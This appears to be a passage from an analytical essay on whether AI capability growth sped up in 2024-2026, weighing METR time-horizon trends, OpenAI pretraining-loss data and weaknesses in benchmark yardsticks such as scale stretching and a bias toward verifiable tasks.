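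It is also important to examine each company before drawing conclusions about the field, because the frontier's slope can change even when no company changes its pace. Suppose that one company's best score starts at 120 and rises 8 points a year, while another's starts at 110 and rises 13. The second overtakes the first after two years, and the frontier's slope then rises from 8 to 13 points a year. In nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI's own pace did change, so a new leader does not fully explain the change in 2024.

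METR only partly disagrees, since it also thinks that other factors mattered more in late 2025. A new method should produce a steeper line that then stays straight or flattens as the easiest gains run out, whereas strong feedback should keep making the line steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. It reported that horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that they were doubling every 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year. So growth on this measure had neither slowed as expected nor clearly accelerated further.

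Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. In November 2026 OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report a two-piece fit in which the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so the spread of reasoning training can't directly explain the change.

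That is the best evidence that something besides reasoning training sped up in 2026, but it doesn't identify the cause. A larger training run lowers the loss without any help from AI, and a greater share of code in the training data could do the same. The later line also covers less than a year. The ratio of 7.1 doesn't mean that OpenAI's models were improving seven times as fast in useful ability, because the same fall in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in ability.

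### Problems with the yardstick

An index can also accelerate because the upper part of its scale is stretched, which turns a straight line into an accelerating curve. An instantaneous change of slope is less vulnerable to this problem, because any smooth stretching multiplies the slopes just before and just after the change by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. But scores that are a few months apart and uncertain by several points can't show that a change was instantaneous.

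*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising METR's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

This could explain some of the rapid growth before late 2024, but not the acceleration in October. In the data Epoch AI used, the best horizon was about 5 minutes in March 2023 and 30 minutes in October 2024. Models were leaving the easy part of the scale just as the growth sped up. If underlying ability had grown steadily, the horizon should have started to grow more slowly at that point.

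Errors in the human times threaten the trend less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because making every horizon twice as long does not affect how quickly horizons double. An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend, but this has not been tested. Such an error could arise if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks.

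An index may tend towards a straight line, dprkay suggests, because benchmark makers react to progress and developers react to benchmarks. This would hide a change of pace. Benchmarks could also create the appearance of one if developers improve faster at the kinds of task they contain than at other work. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can reward correct ones during training.

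Tests of less checkable work suggest this concern is justified. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results concern the level of ability, which can be low and still be rising quickly.

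*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from capability scores with horizons on real internal work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the internal ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. A constant ratio would leave the growth rate unchanged, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. The record covers only four months, and the internal tasks may have become harder as researchers gave the models more ambitious work. Repeating a fixed set of those tasks with each new model would show how much of the difference comes from changes in the tasks.
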